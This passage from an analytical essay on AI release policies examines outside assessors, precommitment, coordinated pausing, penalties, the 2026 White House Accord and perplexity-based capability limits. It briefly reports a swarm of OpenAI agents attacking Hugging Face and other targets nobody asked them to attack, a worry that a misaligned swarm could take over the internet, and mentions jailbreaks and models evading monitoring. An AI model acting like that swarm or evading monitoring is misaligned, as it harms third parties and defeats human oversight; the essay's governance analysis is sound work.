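A developer could guard against distorted beliefs by keeping a strict rule and letting outsiders decide whether a model has triggered it. Assessors with no stake in the launch lose nothing by reporting bad news. Bénabou's model also gives a reason to arrange this early. Before the news arrives, members of a group can see that they would benefit from protecting dissenters, but if the news is bad, they may all prefer to ignore whoever brings it.

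METR's work on Opus 4.6 shows that outsiders can help. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no, and METR (2026) reported publicly that the company had reached the right conclusion on inadequate evidence. Anthropic seems to accept the general point, writing in the July 2026 version of its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to determine whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

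So far, such reviews have left much of the control with the developer. METR published its review in May, when Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months, so the review could not have affected the release. Assessors who worked inside the company before launch could avoid that delay. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication. It made no redactions, but METR wants future agreements to let the company redact but not veto. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not request one for the August report. Williams and Freund had warned that the company would be "grading its own homework" without broader outside review.

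Outside assessors can have motivated beliefs too. Karnofsky points out that many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company. An assessor that hopes for donations or another contract has something to lose by reporting bad news. Gallagher argues that even honest auditors achieve little if the company has written a standard that is easy to pass.

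If each developer hired its own assessor, the unilateralist's curse would remain even if every assessor were perfectly honest. Release would still depend on the lowest of the five estimates, and with the earlier numbers the chance of a wrong release would still be 58%. If all five developers accepted the verdict of a single assessor, that chance would fall to 16%, though any mistake would then affect all of them. If they instead accepted the average of five independent assessors' estimates, it would fall to about 1%. METR took a small step towards shared assessment with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This was a pilot exercise, and it gave METR no say over any release.

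## What a self-imposed rule can fix

An outside assessor can only apply the rule a developer has written, and the developer can usually rewrite it. Whether the developer wants to rewrite it depends on what the rule was for. The two diagnoses suggest that a self-imposed rule should work for developers that misjudge risk under pressure and fail for those that race despite understanding the risk. The two-developer example supports part of this prediction.

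### What the rule is worth to each developer

In that example, waiting is worth 0 to a developer if its rival waits and −12 if the rival releases. Releasing is worth −5 if the rival waits and −10 if the rival releases. Suppose that on a quiet day the developer adopts a rule requiring it to wait. The table shows how much better or worse off the rule makes it.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
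| Developer misjudges the risk as 3%, real effect | +5 | −2 |
| Developer misjudges the risk as 3%, effect as it seems under pressure | −2 | −9 |
| Developer sees the risk correctly | 0 | −2 |
| Developer sees the risk correctly and gains 15 by releasing alone | −5 | −2 |

A developer that misjudges the risk would release while its rival waits, so the rule leaves it 5 better off by its own calm estimate. A developer that judges the risk correctly gains nothing from the rule if its rival waits, because it would have waited anyway. If the rival releases, the rule leaves that developer 2 worse off, so it has a good reason to repeal the rule and won't regret doing so when calm. When releasing alone brings in 15, the rule leaves this developer worse off whatever the rival does.

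But the rule doesn't always help the developer that misjudges. If the rival releases, waiting also lowers that developer's payoff by 2, so the rule raises its average payoff only if the chance of the rival releasing is below 5/7. People who want a rule to guard against their own bad judgment still have to judge correctly, when they write it, how likely their rivals are to release.

The developer that needs the rule also most wants to be rid of it, because under pressure the rule seems to lower its payoff by 2 or even 9. Suppose that breaking or repealing the rule carries a reputational penalty of 3. Releasing against a waiting rival then looks worth 2 − 3 = −1 to the misjudging developer, so it waits. The same penalty holds back a clear-sighted developer whose rival releases, because releasing would give it −10 − 3 = −13, which is worse than the −12 from waiting. A self-imposed rule can therefore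 restrain a developer in a race, but the developer has no reason of its own to set up the penalty. Outsiders might want it to, since its restraint cuts the chance of at least one disaster from 19% to 10%.

These figures cover only what happens at launch, with the rival's choice held fixed. Even a developer that never makes a mistake can gain from a rule that changes what other people do before launch.

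### Why people bind themselves

Jon Elster, a social theorist at Columbia University, has written about precommitment since the 1970s. His usual example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In *Ulysses Revisited*, Elster (2000) explains that people may restrict their own choices to protect themselves against passion, a change in their preferences, or two kinds of time-inconsistency, where the plan that looks best today will no longer look best when the time comes to carry it out.

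Passion is the closest to the degraded-judgment diagnosis. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) describes the traditional claim that people precommit while calm to prevent later decisions driven by passion.

Preferences can change without any error. An executive who cared mostly about safety when the company was small may care more about growth once it has shareholders, and a hasty release may then serve the new preferences well. A rule would protect the old preferences against the new ones, but someone would have to explain why the old ones should take priority.

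Time-inconsistency can come from giving extra weight to immediate gains, as the developer did when it counted this quarter's gain at two and a half times its value. It can also come from how other people react to a plan, even when the planner's judgment is sound.

Elster also lists the ways people bind themselves: removing options, attaching penalties to them, delaying access to them, or avoiding learning that they exist. Release policies mostly attach penalties. A company could also use a rough equivalent of ignorance by keeping the people who assess a model from learning the launch date or a rival's test scores. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, not knowing who was ahead never made the race more dangerous.

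Elster later became less sure that this account fits rules made by groups. He had seen constitutions as a way for a nation to bind itself, until the historian Jens Arup Seip objected that people in politics try "only to bind others". In his *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000), Elster says he finds this too sweeping but closer to the truth about constitutions than his old view. He points out that even Ulysses restricted other people, by stopping the rowers' ears with wax.

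Within a company, the people who write the release policy restrict others, such as later executives, sales staff and engineers who would rather work on something else. Karnofsky also hoped that these policies would lead to regulation, which would bind other companies. People can write a rule for others without doubting their own judgment, but they need to keep their authority for the rule to hold, so a change of leadership may threaten it more than a stressful week before a launch does.

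### Changing what a rival does

Elster distinguishes strategic from nonstrategic precommitment. The economist Thomas Schelling analyzes the strategic kind in his classic paper *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), arguing that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. He is then better off walking away from any higher price, so if the seller would rather sell at $16,000 than not at all, the buyer gets the house for that price.

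A self-imposed rule can also help a developer whose judgment is sound. Suppose each of the two developers expects the other to release, so both release and get −10. If one visibly binds itself to wait, the other would get 0 for waiting and −5 for releasing, so it waits too. Both then get 0, and the first developer has gained 10 by giving up an option, even though neither had misjudged the risk.

The rival might release anyway, either because it misjudges the risk as 3% or because it gains 15 by releasing alone. The bound developer then gets −12. If p is the chance of facing such a rival, binding is worth −12p on average, compared with −10 when both release, so binding is better if p is below 5/6, or about 83%. To give such a rival a reason to wait, the developer would need a commitment that depends on what the rival does.

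A self-imposed rule can influence a rival only if the rival learns of it and believes it before making its own decision. Schelling warns that a commitment is a "needless surrender of flexibility" unless the other side can see and understand it. A secret threshold could protect a developer against its own bad judgment, but it would not influence a rival.

A vague threshold isn't much better. In 1950, the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to European countries with especially sound policies and less to those without them. It hadn't yet set the base amounts, which would depend on judgment, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had made the adjustments. Schelling, who worked on the Marshall Plan, writes that this incentive scheme "suffered from implausibility". If a developer decides by "holistic judgment" whether a model has crossed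 a threshold, a rival would also struggle to check whether the developer had followed its rule.

The two purposes can therefore require different triggers. A developer guarding against bad judgment wants the trigger that tracks the danger most closely, while one trying to influence a rival wants a trigger the rival can check, even if the measure is crude. Schelling accepts that a threat may need some arbitrary elements, such as a penalty for carrying weapons instead of for using them.

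### A planner who makes no mistakes

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott show that a government can do worse by choosing the best policy at each moment than by following a rule, even if it knows exactly what its policies will do and has a fixed, agreed goal.

One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. But once the houses exist, the best policy is to protect them with expensive dams. People foresee this and build houses, and the government then builds the dams. If people had been sure that the government would never build dams, they would have stayed away.

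In a two-period version, the government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, and people make decisions x₁ and x₂. S is social welfare, and the functions X₁ and X₂ describe how people's decisions depend on policy, including the policy they expect later. A government that chooses π₂ when the second period arrives takes x₁ as given. It sets

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

The best plan also takes account of how the expected π₂ changes what people do in the first period:

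∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ + ∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁] = 0.

In the flood plain, x₁ is the decision to build and π₂ is the decision about dams. A government with discretion ignores the last term because the houses are already built. Kydland and Prescott stress that policymakers need rules for this reason, not because they are "stupid or evil".

Something similar can happen inside an AI company that has no rivals. Suppose releasing a model on time brings in 12 but carries an expected loss of 10 from disaster. If engineers build safeguards beforehand, at a cost of 1, the expected loss falls to 4 and the company gets 12 − 4 − 1 = 7.

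If the engineers don't build the safeguards, managers can release without them, which leaves the company with 12 − 10 = 2. They can also delay while the engineers catch up, but that cuts revenue to 5 and leaves 5 − 4 − 1 = 0, so they release. The engineers have plenty of other work, so if they expect this, they never build the safeguards. A firm rule against releasing without safeguards makes the launch depend on the engineers' work, so they do it, and the company gets 7 instead of 2.

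The managers estimated the risk correctly from the start. But the rule works only if the engineers believe the managers will enforce it, and the engineers know that if they ignore it, the managers will be better off waiving it.

Kydland and Prescott also describe a constitution that seems to be an exception to Seip's remark. A majority of workers might choose to limit its own power to seize capitalists' wealth, because people who feel safe from seizure will save more, and wages will then rise. The workers bind themselves in order to change what other people do.

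### Who can undo the rule

All these benefits depend on the rule still being in force when someone wants to break it. Critics of Anthropic's policy object that a rule its author can amend at will is not a commitment. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. The policy's text, however, had always allowed revisions. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear". He later explained that he had meant only that the policy specified the conditions, not that they would never change.

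The objection is right about a rule that is effortless to amend, but a rule that is hard to amend is still a precommitment, though perhaps a weak one. Karnofsky says he began pushing for the new version of Anthropic's policy in February 2025 and that the change took a year of effort. The pressure before a typical launch lasts much less than a year, so a delay that long could give people time to calm down. It gives little protection once people have changed their minds permanently or have a lasting incentive to race, as the removal of the pause commitment in 2026 suggests.

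In *Ulysses Unbound*, Krzysztof Pelc (2026), a professor of international relations at Oxford, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. They had at least heard him say beforehand that they should ignore his later pleas. A board that is told a test is too strict and asked to approve an amendment has no such guidance, because people who have found a real flaw and people who are desperate to launch will make the same request.

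*Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2000) quotes the philosopher Spinoza, who thought that ministers who refuse a command that breaks the king's own fundamental laws are still obeying him completely. Joseph promised this kind of refusal if ordered to train a model in breach of Anthropic's policy. But Spinoza's example was Persia, where even the king could not repeal established laws. A company can repeal its rules, so a board or trust also needs a veto over amendments.

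The people with the veto don't need perfect judgment. If managers put the risk at 3% and directors put it at 6.5%, halfway to the true figure, releasing alone looks worth 5 − 6.5 = −1.5 to the directors, and they refuse. But they will approve the release if they accept the managers' 3%.

In a race, a veto helps only if its holders want something different from the company. Directors who care only about the company's payoff will agree to release if the rival is releasing, because releasing improves that payoff by 2. Trustees who also count harm to outsiders will refuse if a disaster would harm outsiders by more than 20, since a 10% chance of that much harm outweighs the gain of 2. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could in principle fill this role. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is better off with the Trust than without it, but he sees little reason to rely on it, given its members and Anthropic's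 past actions.

**Outside sign-off.** Schelling noted that the seller can find the third party to the buyer's bet and pay a modest sum to have it cancelled. A developer could likewise press an assessor to waive a rule. Schelling's remedy is to bet with several people, so that it costs too much to bring them all into the negotiation. Karnofsky has the opposite worry, that Anthropic has "relatively little recourse" if a reviewer unreasonably criticises it in public, partly because it chose the reviewer itself and would have to argue about private details. That is a drawback, but a reviewer the company could easily overrule would not bind it.

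**Delayed amendment.** Kydland and Prescott suggest that new economic policy rules should take effect only two years after Congress passes them. Schelling mentions time locks on bank vaults, which protect the staff because a robber gains nothing by threatening them. A developer could similarly let its rule be tightened at once but loosened only after a delay. Two years is probably too long for AI, given how quickly people learn about new models. Even a few months could be enough to make an amendment come too late for the model awaiting release, which removes much of the temptation to ask for one. However, a faulty test could then hold back a harmless model for just as long. Kydland and Prescott allow exceptions for emergencies, but a developer in a race might well call a rival's launch an emergency. A delay also only postpones repeal if the incentive to race lasts.

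**Public reporting.** When Anthropic switched on its stronger protections in May 2025, it published a report on them. Karnofsky has since often heard colleagues point out that if they changed a protection, they would have to explain why in the next update. He likes this because it discourages changes that add risk but doesn't forbid them. For a similar reason, Kydland and Prescott want rules simple enough that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. But Schelling notes that anyone who backs down from a commitment needs an excuse, preferably a new reading of the commitment. A complicated rule makes such an excuse easier to find.

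Reporting also works only if someone cares about what is reported. Mowshowitz and Habryka both think Anthropic should face consequences for breaking its promises, even though Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks the company was right to drop it. Such consequences make the next promise more believable. Karnofsky complains that people treated the policy as a "sacred cow" and saw any loosening as dishonorable, which makes it harder to fix a bad rule. Both concerns seem fair. A company that expects a heavy penalty for every correction may also promise less to begin with.

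### What Anthropic's rule achieved

The best evidence that a self-imposed rule can change what a developer does comes from Anthropic's work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The company's policy required strong resistance to jailbreaks that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached the level of resistance it did without something very much like this policy.

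Researchers prioritized new filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, largely because of the policy. But much of the work was more mundane. Engineers had to build the filters into the company's products, keep their running costs low and update the products when the filters changed. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decide whom to exempt, and make sure that partners offering the models on their own platforms ran the same filters. Many of these people were busy and had their own views about what was dangerous. Because of the policy, they all knew that getting the filters in place was a company goal, and one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, kept track of the decisions that affected it.

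A self-imposed rule can give teams a shared goal, a benefit that neither the degraded-judgment nor the race-incentives diagnosis mentions. Without that goal, some teams would have given the work priority and others would not, even if everyone had judged the risk correctly. The benefit also didn't require rivals to do anything. This is similar to the example of the engineers who build safeguards only if they expect a launch to depend on them.

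This is one insider's account, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without the policy. Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies, which gives him a reason to see successes. But he also led the effort to replace this one, and he is unsure whether resistance to these particular jailbreaks was worth the attention it got.

The policy worked less well on security. It led Anthropic to put more effort into protecting its systems, especially by limiting how quickly data could leave them, which makes a model harder to steal. But staff disagreed about the goal. Some thought the goal included stopping theft by skilled employees with authorised access, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks the company would probably have met even without the data limits. He also worries that the focus on theft drew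 attention away from many small, unglamorous security improvements.

The next level of protection seemed so far out of reach that staff lost their earlier urgency. They could try long shots that would probably waste resources, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. Because of these experiences, Karnofsky prefers ambitious but achievable targets. He compares this to running a 5K, where he runs faster when he tries to beat his personal record than when he tries to set a world record.

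The earlier example shows why a target that is too ambitious can be worse than none. Suppose the engineers try to build the safeguards but have only a 20% chance of finishing on time. If they fail, the launch slips and the company gets 0. The rule is then worth 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.4 to the company, less than the 2 it would get without the rule. With these payoffs, the company does better under the rule only if the chance of success is above 2/7, or about 29%. This includes only the company's own payoff, and outsiders might still prefer the delay.

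Karnofsky also thinks most of the policy's force came from everyone knowing that the company's leaders had publicly backed a goal. If so, embarrassment and poor performance reviews might motivate people nearly as well as the threat of a pause, and Anthropic could keep that motivation without binding its release decisions. Mowshowitz worries about losing the pressure of having to stop. The jailbreak work can't settle this disagreement, because Anthropic did much of it while its policy still called for a pause if the protections were not ready.

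## What agreements and regulation can fix

A developer's own rule can't stop a rival from releasing, and if the rival releases, the developer has a reason to drop the rule. Agreements and laws can apply to both developers, but how strong they have to be depends on why the developers would otherwise release.

In the original two-developer example, where releasing alone brings in 5, credible assurance that the rival will wait is enough, because each developer prefers to wait unless it thinks the chance of its rival releasing is above about 71%. If releasing alone brings in 15, this assurance doesn't help, and something has to make releasing less attractive.

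### Promises that depend on the rival

A developer can promise to wait for as long as its rival waits, and to release if the rival does. In 2023, METR suggested an escape clause for developers whose rivals press ahead without similar protections, which amounts to such a promise.

In the assurance game, the promise commits a developer only to what it would want to do anyway, but it is useful because the rival learns about it. In the prisoner's dilemma, it also works as a threat, because a developer that releases first has the market to itself only until its rival releases too. Suppose the gain of 15 builds up evenly over a year and stops growing once the rival releases. With an expected loss of 10, releasing first is worthwhile only if the rival takes more than eight months to respond.

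A developer that sees the risk as 3% expects to lose only 3, so it would go first if it expected about two and a half months alone. A conditional promise can therefore restrain developers that misjudge the risk and face a strong incentive to race, but the rival has to notice and respond more than three times as fast as it would with a developer that judges the risk correctly. If releasing alone brings in only 5, the developer that misjudges the risk needs about seven months alone to gain by going first, and one that judges it correctly never gains.

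Carrying out the threat makes everyone less safe, since a second release raises the chance of at least one disaster from 10% to 19%. A developer could also carry it out by mistake. If each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the other is going ahead, the chance that both keep waiting is only 81%. Pressure probably makes such mistakes more common, because a developer that wants to launch would find it convenient to believe its rival is reckless. OpenAI requires itself to rigorously confirm a rival's release and to announce any loosening of its own rules, which offers some protection.

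A developer's default when it lacks good evidence about its rivals may matter more than the exact condition in its promise. Under an escape clause, the developer keeps its rule unless it has evidence that others are careless. Anthropic's 2026 promise to match its competitors applies only if there is strong evidence that all of them are careful. Karnofsky says such evidence is very hard to get, so a developer would usually wait under an escape clause and go ahead under a promise like Anthropic's.

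### When voluntary commitments work

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models how promises of this sort could spread. Two teams race for a prize B, which takes W steps on average. At each step, a team can act safely, which costs c and advances it at speed 1, or unsafely, which costs nothing and advances it at a higher speed s. A team that acts unsafely has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

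If the prize is much larger than what the teams earn along the way, only a few payoffs matter. In units of B/W, each team gets 1/2 if both are safe and s(1 − p)/2 if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, it gets s(1 − p) and the safe team gets almost nothing. Both teams therefore do better by being safe together if

p > 1 − 1/s.

But teams in the model copy whatever has worked for others, and safety spreads reliably only if it beats cutting corners against an even mix of safe and unsafe teams. That requires 1/2 > 3s(1 − p)/2, or

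p > 1 − 1/(3s).

Suppose cutting corners makes a team 50% faster. If the risk is below 33%, both teams are better off cutting corners, and they do. If it is above 78%, they act safely without any regulation. Between those values, both teams would be better off acting safely, but they tend to cut corners. This middle range includes both games from the two-developer example. It is a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of about 67% and an assurance game above that.

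A regulator that punishes all corner-cutting helps in the middle range but makes the teams worse off when the risk is low. To punish only where it helps, the regulator would need to know the risk and the speed advantage in advance. Han and colleagues instead let the teams decide whether to promise safety before they race. The promise takes effect only if both agree. If one team breaks it, the other team or an outside institution can slow the offender down, though a team that punishes its rival also slows itself. Nobody punishes a team that refuses to promise, but a rival that was willing to promise then cuts corners too.

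With these options, teams act safely more often in the middle range than under punishment alone, and they stay free to take risks when the risk is low. The scheme depends on someone seeing who broke a promise and being able to slow them down. It also applies to short races, where the final prize far outweighs the earnings along the way.

The scheme seems better suited to developers that judge the risk accurately than to ones that misjudge it. If the true risk is 50% and a developer believes it is 30%, the developer will think cutting corners is best for everyone and see no reason to promise anything. Teams in the model would eventually learn otherwise by copying more successful teams over many races, but frontier developers can't learn about catastrophes that way.

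Disasters in the model also harm only the team that caused them, which is why corner-cutting can count as good for everyone even when the risk of disaster is nearly a third. If disasters harm outsiders as well, there is much less reason to let a developer opt out.

### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated pausing*, a GovAI paper (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), proposes a more detailed agreement. When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops training and deploying it. Other developers learn of the result and pause work on similar models. Work resumes only after someone has analysed the capability and adequate precautions are in place. During the pause, developers also stop publishing related research and restrict access to similar models that are already in use. They couldn't restrict access to models whose weights anyone can download, so participants would have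 to stop releasing frontier models openly.

The scheme comes in four versions. Developers can pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, or all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any model fails its tests. In the last version, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

Under coordinated pausing, a developer loses less by admitting that its model is dangerous. Under a self-imposed rule, a developer that reports a failed test and waits gets −12 if its rival releases. If the report makes the rival wait too, both get 0. That removes much of the pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic, where a finding of danger would have stopped only that company. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma could still hide a failed test and gain 5 if its rival is waiting, so honest reporting needs some enforcement. Alaga and Schuett suggest protecting whistleblowers,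 giving an outside body the right to inspect documents and interview staff, and writing contracts that make a developer liable for breaking its promise.

If any developer can trigger a pause for all, the unilateralist's curse is reversed, and the developer with the highest estimate of the risk decides for everyone. In the earlier example, the five careful developers' estimates have a standard deviation of 5 points. If an estimate of 5% or more counts as a failed test, the chance that nobody raises the alarm about a model with a true risk of 10% is only about 1 in 10,000. But if the true risk is 3%, at least one developer raises the alarm 88% of the time, and all five stop unnecessarily. A single, equally accurate shared auditor would stop the 3% model only about 34% of the time, though it would also miss the 10% model 16% of the time.

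Alaga and Schuett say that the threshold should be very high because a pause is so intrusive, but also that missing a dangerous model must be avoided. They don't settle how to balance the two. Another advantage of a shared auditor is that it gains nothing from false alarms, whereas a developer that has fallen behind might welcome a pause that stops the leader.

### Evaluators inside the companies

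All these agreements require developers to know what their rivals are doing. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) makes this the first of three steps for slowing AI development. He wrote it in September, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

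Each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of an employee. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. He writes that Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals and has since begun working with such evaluators.

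In an assurance game, reports from credible evaluators could be all that developers need to hold back. A developer that thinks its rival is 80% likely to release will release too, but it may lower that estimate enough to wait if evaluators report that the rival is holding back. Evaluators at one company can only reassure the others, though, so Anthropic would learn nothing about OpenAI by opening its own offices to evaluators.

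Evaluators could also catch a cheating developer sooner. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's cases, pacing held only if cheating was detected within about a month. Many of a developer's most important capabilities appear first in models that only its staff can use, so rivals relying on public releases might easily take longer than that to notice. Gan notes that a shared rule has the same weakness, since a developer that advances secretly while everyone else complies still improves its odds of winning.

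Revealing too much carries some risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that knew who was ahead usually took fewer precautions. Evaluators could limit this risk by reporting whether a company has kept its promises without publishing how capable its newest model is.

If developers misjudge the risk, outside evaluators can challenge the 3% estimate before the launch, which METR's review of Opus 4.6 came too late to do. Their objection may change the decision, but managers who can overrule their own engineers can also overrule outside evaluators. If developers judge the risk correctly but face a prisoner's dilemma, knowing that the other is waiting gives each a reason to release. Evaluators then help only if someone else punishes the breaches they catch.

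### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a law penalizes any developer that releases. In the prisoner's dilemma, releasing instead of waiting gains a developer 5 if its rival waits and 2 if its rival releases, so any penalty above 5 makes waiting the better choice in both cases. The table shows what happens when developers also misjudge the risk.

| | Penalty needed to keep both waiting once both wait | Penalty needed to make waiting best whatever the rival does |
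| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain of 5, risk seen as 10% | None | Above 2 |
| Gain of 5, risk seen as 3% | Above 2 | Above 9 |
| Gain of 15, risk seen as 10% | Above 5 | Above 5 |
| Gain of 15, risk seen as 3% | Above 12 | Above 12 |

In the last row, releasing alone looks worth 15 − 3 = 12. A legislator who assumes that developers see the risk correctly might set the penalty at 6. Releasing alone would still look worth 6. If the rival also releases, releasing would look worth −9, which is better than the −12 from waiting. Both developers would therefore release and pay the penalty. With the true risk at 10%, each would end up at −16, worse off than with no law.

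The two problems need penalties of 2 and 5 when each occurs alone, but a penalty of 12 when they occur together. In the original game, releasing alone is worse than waiting by 5. This margin offsets 5 of either problem's effect when only one is present, and still only 5 of their combined effect when both are. A regulator that studies each problem separately and adds the results will therefore set a penalty of 7, which is too low.

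Penalties also have to account for undetected breaches. If the regulator detects only half of all breaches, the penalty must be twice as large, above 10 for clear-sighted developers and above 24 for the others. Better detection would allow smaller penalties, which is another reason to want evaluators inside the companies.

When the developer pays also matters. A fine for releasing costs the same whatever the developer thinks of the risk, but a developer that underestimates the chance of a disaster also underestimates what liability for one will cost it. In the prisoner's dilemma, extra liability above 50 deters a developer that correctly sees a 10% risk (0.10 × 50 = 5), but one that sees a 3% risk would need to face more than 400 (0.03 × 400 = 12). A fine on release therefore works much better for developers that misjudge the risk. The law could go further and require permission before release,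 so that release depends on the regulator's estimate of the risk instead of the developer's.

### The White House Accord

American developers' main joint commitment so far includes no penalty. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that each company should have four layers of oversight under the accord: internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the results and makes sure problems get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

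The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and each developer still gains as much as before by going faster. Audits can lower the danger by making developers put more effort into safety, but developers respond by speeding up. In Gan's model, if audits push every developer to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, racing developers increase their capability research from 50% to 75% of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. With the same effort on safety and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%. If audits instead make safety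 research more productive, faster racing cancels 26–34% of the benefit.

This conclusion assumes that developers know the hazard and are racing for the prize. If they were racing only because they badly underestimated the hazard, an audit that corrected their estimates would cut the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model from 75% to 12%, even with no limit on speed. So the accord could be nearly useless or very valuable, depending on which diagnosis is right. But under the accord auditors assess whether a company's controls work, which is only part of estimating the risk. Companies also don't have to publish the results, so a board committee that shares the managers' optimism could read a worrying audit and keep the launch date.

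### Limits on speed

Gan finds that a common rule on how much computing power goes to capability research would slow a race between developers who see the hazard correctly, but the rule has to be strict to achieve much. Cutting that share from 50% to 25% for everyone lengthens the critical period only from 18 to about 22 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 66%. A common limit of 10% lowers it to 52%, whereas one developer adopting that limit alone lowers it only to 68%. If the rule may delay AI by at most a year, it can lower the chance of catastrophe to 47% at best.

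Complete openness would also slow developers to the pace a common rule would set, without an order to do so. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard created by its own research. Actual openness falls well short of this, since companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals read what they publish. Openness also conflicts with coordinated pausing, which requires developers to be able to withdraw a model.

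Slowing down helps only if developers learn something useful in the meantime. In Gan's model, if safety research achieves nothing, delay only adds months of exposure to existing AI systems, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. Amodei similarly thinks the pause some people called for in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had then. He believes they can learn more from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

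Amodei's second step is therefore for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and his third is for their governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. In November, he proposed five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit speed so that AI doesn't fully take over its own improvement, and it would control the pace of frontier development. The first three principles mostly help people judge the risk and check on each other. Only the last two act directly on the race and need penalties larger than what a company gains by breaking them. Companies could accept the first three, resist the others, and still say they support regulation.

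Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, published their own proposal on 30 November 2026. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, but developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In its present form, the proposal could help developers in an assurance game, where a shared, visible limit makes it easier to trust a rival, but it would not stop them from defecting in a prisoner's dilemma.

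OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. A lower score means better predictions. A number leaves less room for wishful interpretation than "holistic judgment", and rivals can compare it. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures while acknowledging that they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Mowshowitz considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures.

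Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on perplexity. One is that it misses the effects of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same perplexity, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has lower perplexity than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

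Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily get around the limit by adjusting its training to make the score look worse without weakening the model. The third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. He suggests also tracking models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

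Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), estimates that freely downloadable models with the same perplexity have improved about half as fast as the best freely downloadable models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because developers racing under such a limit would move their effort to whatever it doesn't cover.

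### Antitrust law

When both developers wait, each gets 0 instead of −10. But a deal that benefits competitors because they all hold back a product resembles a cartel, and antitrust law restricts such deals. Alaga and Schuett single out antitrust as an obstacle to coordinated pausing, and Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. A law firm that Gan cites says even the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns.

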